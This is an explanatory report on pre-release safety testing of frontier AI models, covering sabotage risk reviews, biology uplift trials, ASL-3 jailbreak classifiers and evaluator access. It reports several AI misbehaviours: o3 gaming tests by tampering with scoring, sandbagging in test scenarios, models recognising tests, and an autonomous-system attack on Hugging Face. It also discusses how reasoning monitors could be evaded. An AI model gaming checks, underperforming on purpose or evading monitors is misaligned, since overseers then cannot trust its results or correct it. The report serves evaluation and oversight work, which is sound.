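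Anthropic's policy also did not require it to follow Apollo's advice or have Apollo test the model again. Its decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 was about weapons. Apollo's advice did have some influence, since it confirmed a serious fault that Anthropic went on to repair, but Anthropic alone decided whether the repair was good enough. Anthropic also published the advice in full, although it was embarrassing and the policy does not seem to have required publication.

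Scheming can also indirectly affect the ratings, because a model that deliberately does badly on a weapons test could get a lower rating than it should. Apollo had found deliberate underperformance in both o3 and the early Opus 4.

Anthropic looked for strategic underperformance by reading samples of Claude Opus 4's reasoning from its weapons, hacking and AI research tests, and saw no sign of it. On one biological test, the version without refusal training planned to give less detailed answers in around 2% of cases, apparently to avoid doing harm. An effect that small would rarely change a rating. However, the check relies on the written reasoning showing why the model acts as it does, and Anthropic acknowledged that the reasoning often omits things that influence the model's behavior.

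### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic returned to the question in October 2025, about five months after releasing Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the work as practice for duties that the Responsible Scaling Policy might impose later. They noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly because of deliberate misuse by people.

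In the full report, Anthropic (2025) put the risk that Opus 4 would take misaligned actions of its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number, because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to harm well enough. The case rests on three claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
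2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The first two claims concern ability and the third concerns inclination. Together they make fairly simple monitoring quite effective. If a model makes frequent mistakes and writes down what it is doing, even patchy monitoring will probably catch it early in a long plan, and Anthropic can then withdraw or retrain it. If it also has no lasting goal, it is unlikely to sabotage its developers' work repeatedly across unconnected conversations.

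The argument is weaker for a single harmful act, which needs neither persistence nor much skill. Anthropic examined nine routes to harm and found it hardest to rule out that Opus 4 would leak the company's confidential information, though it considered leaks the least directly connected to a catastrophe. It rated its monitoring and related safeguards as strong protection against only one of the nine routes and weak protection against three.

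Anthropic tested the second claim by instructing Opus 4 to secretly sabotage its work. With its written reasoning switched on, the model could not avoid mentioning the secret task. But Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, so, as with a low score on a weapons test, the model may be more capable than the result suggests.

METR, an outside reviewer, read the unredacted report and interviewed key employees. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR's main objection concerned the second claim. A model might need to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, but it might never write down a simple preference for a bad goal or a simple recognition that it was being tested. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning without Anthropic's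 tests making it obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

The review also found that Anthropic had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning during training, which probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Staff had misunderstood one another about this, which became clear only when METR asked questions. Because Anthropic had been relying on that written reasoning as evidence, this is a good argument for letting outsiders question a company's staff as well as test its models.

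By the time Anthropic published the report, it had released two newer models that the report did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the tests it had used on Opus 4.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies a longer version of the same argument to two much stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that this claim may be wrong and that the models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

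Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

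The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Apollo had given much the same reason for not worrying about o1 in December 2024. Almost two years later, the main reason for reassurance was still the models' limited abilities, rather than confidence in how they would choose to act. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and there were signs of this within weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

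## The short outside testing of OpenAI o3 and its rating just below High

METR had much less to work with when it tested OpenAI o3 in the spring of 2025. It spent 15 days on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, which OpenAI released together on 16 April. OpenAI gave METR earlier checkpoints, some results from the company's own tests, and background to help interpret them.

METR tested what the models could do by themselves at a computer. The closest decision in the release was about biology, where OpenAI relied on its own tests and judged o3 to be just below the High threshold.

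### A time horizon of an hour and a half

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 1 hour and 30 minutes for o3 and about 1 hour and 15 minutes for o4-mini. These figures describe how hard the tasks are, so a model with a 90-minute horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

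Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier progress. The second finding is more worrying, because a company that plans its safeguards around steady progress will have them ready too late if progress speeds up. But METR had recently updated its set of tasks, so it could not directly compare o3's figure with its earlier results.

METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It also thought that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a model's abilities after training. Stronger assurances might require testing models during development, checking whether they are hiding their abilities, and allowing for known weaknesses in the methods used to draw those abilities out. OpenAI had published the same caution, word for word, in its GPT-4.5 system card seven weeks earlier.

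### Cheating on the tests

METR detected cheating in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure. The rate varied widely between tasks. When METR asked o3 to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs so that its program appeared implausibly fast.

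That is 21% of the runs on one task, so the 1% average is a poor guide to how o3 behaves when cheating is easy or tempting. Both figures include only the cheating METR noticed.

METR gave successful cheats a score of zero. This stops a model from raising its time horizon by cheating, but it can make the model look weaker than it is, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Any cheats METR missed would make the model look stronger than it is. The problem has since grown, and by 2026 METR's estimate for one OpenAI model depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

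A model that cheats might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. METR noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs, but Apollo had seen the model do it in some test scenarios. Sandbagging might not show up in outputs, and OpenAI acknowledged that detecting it reliably would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning.

### What more time can reveal

METR's earlier test of o1 shows how much a result can depend on the testers' preparation. o1 at first scored below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It exceeded that score only after METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step.

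Even then, METR thought that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious. For example, if a model failed 60 out of 100 attempts and 70% of those failures were spurious, 42 of them would be poor evidence about its ability. Its success rate with a perfect set-up could then be anywhere from 40% to 82%. o1 also solved a reasoning task on which METR had never seen a public model succeed, which was a more direct hint that it was stronger than its score.

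METR had even less time with o1-preview. It received the model on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. METR found that o1-preview was no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

According to the GPT-4.5 system card by OpenAI (2025), METR then had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a large model without o1's long reasoning. METR ran what the card calls "quick experiments", using scaffolding it had optimised for o1, and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes. GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the internal results OpenAI had shared.

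This agreement made METR's quick test more credible, since a very unsuitable set-up would probably have produced a different ranking. METR considered checking a developer's internal results a promising approach. Such checks can save an outside tester weeks of work, but the tester then depends on the company to choose which results to share, and both sets of tests may miss the same abilities.

METR had about twice as long to test o3 as it had for GPT-4.5, and again had some of OpenAI's results for comparison. But OpenAI's card gives no estimate of how many of o3's failures were spurious, so readers cannot tell whether better scaffolding would have raised the time horizon slightly or doubled it.

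Apollo, another outside tester, also ran into limits. It planned up to five attempts at each of its sabotage tests, but "operational constraints" left it with only one attempt in some cases and no result for certain o3 tests. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3's hacking skills and found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

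### Reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

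GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had gone through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times' sources attributed the shorter testing since then to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved, called the shorter testing "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

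OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This reply has some merit, since OpenAI used o1-preview to grade o3's long answers about biological threats, which would have taken human experts much longer. OpenAI could also reuse the human scores it had collected for o1. But automation helps less with adapting scaffolding or working out why a model failed, which is where METR's extra effort on o1 was useful.

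The comparison with GPT-4 is also rather loose. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but did not disclose how long each of them had the model. This detail comes from a blogger's list of testing periods, compiled with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked (miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). Its figures for METR's work on OpenAI's models are:

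| Model | Release | METR's testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |

METR's testing time therefore increased up to GPT-5, so testing did not simply get shorter with each model. The Financial Times may still have been right, since its sources included other testers and were comparing o3 with GPT-4. Fifteen days is also short by the later standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which in July 2025 described at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and evaluation method.

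The Financial Times also reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final model. OpenAI handled this better with o3 than with o1, because it ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it was about to launch. But METR's published results came from earlier checkpoints.

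The other complaint was about fine-tuning. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reported GPT-4o's success on one biological task after fine-tuning but had given no such results for newer models. OpenAI said there was no standard requirement and that it followed best practices. The o3 card's example of custom training is creating a helpful-only model, not fine-tuning on biology.

### Why OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology

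o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI released under its revised Preparedness Framework, which no longer had a Medium rating. The Safety Advisory Group only had to decide whether they reached High in any of three categories, and it decided that they did not.

Biology was the category closest to a High rating. As with o1, OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. It also repeated a warning from its deep research card, published earlier in 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create such threats, which would make them High. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

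OpenAI based the rating on four written tests:

| Test | o3's result | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Above 20% at each of five stages, without refusal training | None reported |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | Above the average person tested | 40% average |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between the two human scores | 63% at the 80th percentile of experts, 80% consensus |
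| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Below the median expert in all versions but one | 42% median, 54% consensus |

On the long questions, the helpful-only o3 could put together information on all five stages. OpenAI thought the test was close to saturation, meaning that it would soon be too easy to show which of the stronger models was better. The versions OpenAI launched refused every question about operational planning.

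The **virology** result is less alarming than it looks, because every model OpenAI tested beat the human average, including GPT-4o. OpenAI had not given this human score when it released o1. If it scored both tests the same way, o1's 59% was already far above that average.

On the tacit knowledge test, o3 scored above the 63% needed to beat about four out of five experts with PhDs. This is more impressive because OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific had never published the questions. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, had also passed that mark, with a score of 67% in the o1-preview card.

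OpenAI o3 had passed two tests that a model rated Low could also pass, and a third was nearly saturated. These results neither show that o3 was High nor help rule it out. Most of the remaining case for a rating below High therefore came from the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answers.

Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA. Only a helpful-only o3 that could browse the web did better than the median expert. That version had the fewest restrictions, so it was the closest to the worst case that a safety test should look for.

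OpenAI had adapted its ProtocolQA questions from a published dataset, so it cautioned that online discussions of ProtocolQA might have contaminated the results. The concern is fair, because a model that was exposed to hints about a question could answer it correctly without being able to diagnose a new failure in a laboratory.

Some of the benefit of browsing should still count, because OpenAI released o3 with web access. Good advice helps a novice whether it comes from the model's own reasoning or from a page it found. Browsing also improved the launched o3's result by 7% on the tacit knowledge test, which is unpublished, so leaked answers cannot explain the gain. Novices can search the web too, so not all of that improvement is uplift, but they may not know what to search for or which pages to trust.

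As with o1, none of the tests measured whether novices did better with the model than without it. None covered chemistry, although the category was called biological and chemical capability. OpenAI prioritized biology because it considered biological threats potentially more severe, and used the biological tests as indicators for the whole category. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access to test the models' biological abilities, but OpenAI did not report what they found.

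The rating was defensible, since o3 fell short of the experts' consensus on both tests where OpenAI reported one. But the evidence does not show that o3 was well below High. OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" probably describes the results better than the rating does.

### The safeguards OpenAI used anyway

Because o3 was rated below High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's formal account of whether its protections are good enough. OpenAI still added a reasoning monitor that checks conversations about biological and chemical risks and can block o3's answers.

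OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had found in about a thousand hours of trying. It would have blocked all but four, or 98.7%. However, the testers had not been working against the monitor. OpenAI said its simulation did not cover attackers who rephrase a blocked question and try again. It relied on additional human monitoring to catch them.

These precautions were sensible for a model so close to the threshold, and they went further than OpenAI's rules required. But as with o1, OpenAI did not have to show that the precautions were sufficient before releasing the model.

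### How outside access has changed since o3

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR could not settle that question for o3 from the model's outputs. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward.

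By June 2026, METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. Readers of the summary therefore cannot know whether OpenAI asked METR to leave anything out.

Measurement remained difficult even with better access. Five months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

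Not every tester got more time. miclchen lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Apollo received a first checkpoint of the model on 24 January and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic made a similar pledge.

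Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators made them public, one of the principles covered in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

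Such a delay makes sense for a universal jailbreak, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company rated a model too low, because the public would want to know that while people are already using the model.

#### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms are much better than those for METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

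METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments. However, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. Its independence therefore depends partly on whether a company would keep cooperating after a damaging report. A ban on vetoes prevents a company from blocking a report, but the company could still refuse to take part in the next assessment.

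#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The assignments are longer than the 15 days METR had with o3. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

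Apollo could therefore study a model while OpenAI was still training it, which METR could not do with o3. But neither Apollo's assignment nor Transluce's covers biological weapons, so neither would provide an outside check on a rating like the one OpenAI gave o3.

Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

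This last restriction could do real damage, because an employee who thinks a test was rushed or a rating was wrong may not want the company to know about the conversation. Talking to staff had already helped in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

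In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company first.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This protection is useful because, if OpenAI keeps the team away from something important, Apollo can at least tell readers what it could not examine.

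## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, and faced a similar problem. It could not establish from its tests whether the model gave novices significant help towards a biological weapon. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. This was the first time it had used those protections for a released model. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ASL-2 protections.

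### From warning signs to a decision

The decision goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic judged it far enough below the company's CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 to be sufficient. But it had done better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic thought its next models might soon reach the threshold.

Anthropic therefore decided to put ASL-3 protections around its next most advanced model even if tests had not yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before its rules required them. It also wanted practice, because it expected the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

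This early choice removed much of the pressure on the people judging the later tests. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model that might have crossed the threshold only if ASL-3 protections or equally good temporary measures were in place. If Anthropic had not prepared, an unclear test result could have delayed the release for a long time, and the people judging the result would have known that.

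During training, Anthropic generally ran every test on each snapshot of both new models, with and without extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or independent work. The decision-makers saw all the scores, so they relied less on a single version than OpenAI had with o1.

The Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised the testers' report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Anthropic did not include the team's criticisms in the system card, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team wanted a different conclusion.

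The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, but they could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. Under Anthropic's policy, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* adds that the company would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the danger more bluntly, telling TIME magazine that the newest AI models might help would-be terrorists create a biological weapon or engineer a pandemic (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

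### The weapons-planning trial

For Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much better novices did with the model than without it, which OpenAI had not reported for o1 or o3. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

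| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 in an earlier round of the trial. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that the risk would remain acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a raw gain of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

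Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was therefore within the acceptable range. Anthropic still decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which seems right for such small groups. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference that one person in a group of nine could make by scoring about 23 points lower.

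The trial also had little chance of showing that the model was dangerous, though it could rule danger out. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the gain 0.75, both below Anthropic's danger levels.

The most reassuring result of the trial was that every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made at least one critical error. Anthropic (2025) left this out of a summary for general readers, which reports that people did about 2.5 times better with Opus 4.

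Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. But the trial may have understated how much Opus 4 could help, because participants had two days and Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with up to a year. People with more time could have used the model to find and fix some of their errors.

Anthropic was also less sure than OpenAI that a lack of laboratory skill would stop a novice. Most experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some suggested that people overstate how much of a barrier it is. Anthropic had funded longer studies of the question, and a large laboratory trial with novices followed in 2026.

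### Expert red teaming and virology tests

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning versions of the models with and without refusal training. Anthropic asked them to judge, without a fixed pass mark, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

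The virology tests gave the strongest sign that Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave the models two long tasks developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Each task had a design part and a laboratory-protocol part. For both tasks, the rule-out mark was 50% and the rule-in mark was 80%.

| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |
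| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |

Opus 4 had five attempts at each task and passed the 80% mark on the first task. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its concern but did not discuss what passing the mark meant. The improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came mainly from the design part, which a model can do entirely on a computer. Opus 4 may not have improved much at guiding someone through the laboratory work.

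The other tests were mostly inconclusive. Human experts averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's virology questions with images, and even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7. The threshold for concern was 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

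Deloitte also wrote those 33 questions, so it was involved in four of the tests. A mistaken assumption by Deloitte about what matters most could therefore have affected several results.

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the harder biology tests and could not complete them consistently. Outside experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model was far below CBRN-4.

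The decision was almost entirely about biology, as OpenAI's had been. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and instead drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The agency can use the classified knowledge that OpenAI's testers lacked, but it gives Anthropic only general results, which Anthropic does not publish.

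### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared for ASL-2. Sonnet 4's ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, well below the 2.8 limit. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. It did a little worse than Sonnet 3.7 on SecureBio's image questions.

The virology results were less reassuring. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 scored below the 80% mark on both tasks, but its policy required evidence that the model lacked the capability. Both scores were between the two marks, where Anthropic had said it would need further evaluation.

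The planning trial and the expert questioning could serve as that further evaluation, and both supported ASL-2. However, the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished model. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

The decision to release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was reasonable if Sonnet 3.7 was safe at that level, since the two models were very similar. But if Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 3.7, it probably repeated the mistake with Sonnet 4. And a user blocked by the new protections on Opus 4 could switch to Sonnet 4, which didn't have them.

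### How the deployment protections work

Anthropic assumes that a novice trying to build a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which could let the novice keep getting those answers. The protections do not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

The main protection is a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to weapons. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The first version covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also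 includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic expected some attacks to get past the classifiers, so it added other measures:

- More powerful classifiers review conversations later. They cannot stop an answer, but they can find jailbreaks and show how often the real-time classifiers block harmless requests.
- Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, with more for those that work on more questions and produce better answers. It also hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
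- When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can generate many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. In one test on about 16,000 prompts, this cut the success rate of attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training the classifier takes 30–40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though putting it into use may take days.
- Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the real-time classifiers. Anthropic checks each organisation by hand and continues to monitor its use.

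### How well the classifiers resisted attack

In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. By Anthropic's estimate, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. In a previous study, invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out most of the answers in the detail an unguarded model would give.

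The jailbreaks also seemed to make the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, the successful answers contained less relevant detail than answers from a helpful-only model. But the testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they may have been able to get more detail if they had kept trying.

These results are encouraging, but they do not apply directly to Opus 4. The challenge tested classifiers that covered chemistry, while Opus 4's covered biology. Anthropic also used smaller classifiers for the release and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it acknowledged that the released system might be easier to break.

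In a test on effective attacks that Anthropic had collected earlier, a near-final version of the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the invited testers. The test covered only known attacks, and determined attackers will look for new ones. Anthropic's bounty programme and other testing had already found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, and Anthropic had a remedy for each.

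The best evidence that the classifiers reduce how much the model helps people in practice is a trial of 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience. Anthropic divided them equally into three groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a jailbreak made by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day that Anthropic gave it because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. However, Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warned that others might work better.

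#### One day in five

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is a surprisingly modest goal for protection against mass-casualty weapons, but it makes sense if an attacker needs help for months, because an occasional day of unrestricted access would not be enough.

Anthropic wasn't confident about that assumption. It acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. Its planning trial supports this worry, since people using Opus 4 improved their plans substantially within two days. Even one day with a good jailbreak could therefore be quite valuable.

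### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who stole the weights of Opus 4 could run the model without classifiers, so Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Most of them were standard practice at other security-conscious companies.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, the limit makes them slow to steal. If a model took up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes could leave per hour, a thief would need at least 100 hours to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

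Anthropic also requires an employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore should not be able to reach the weights easily. Staff computers run only approved software. In addition, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that Anthropic had expected to need.

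### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 release, critics pointed out that it had recently changed its rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. This was meant to put the next set of rules in place before a more dangerous model existed.

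On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had abandoned this promise. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that changes go through a set process that includes board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests that would give warning of those capabilities.

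Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release. In the policy's public changelog, Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so preparing tests one level ahead would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it introduced stronger protections. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic mentioned only the new promise.

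The explanation has some merit, because two models can be dangerous in different ways and a single scale of levels may not fit both. Anthropic had also kept part of the original promise by defining the CBRN-4 threshold and testing Opus 4 against it. But it had not said what protections ASL-4 would require. A future model could therefore cross CBRN-4 before anyone outside the company knew what Anthropic would have to do about it, which is the situation the promise was supposed to prevent.

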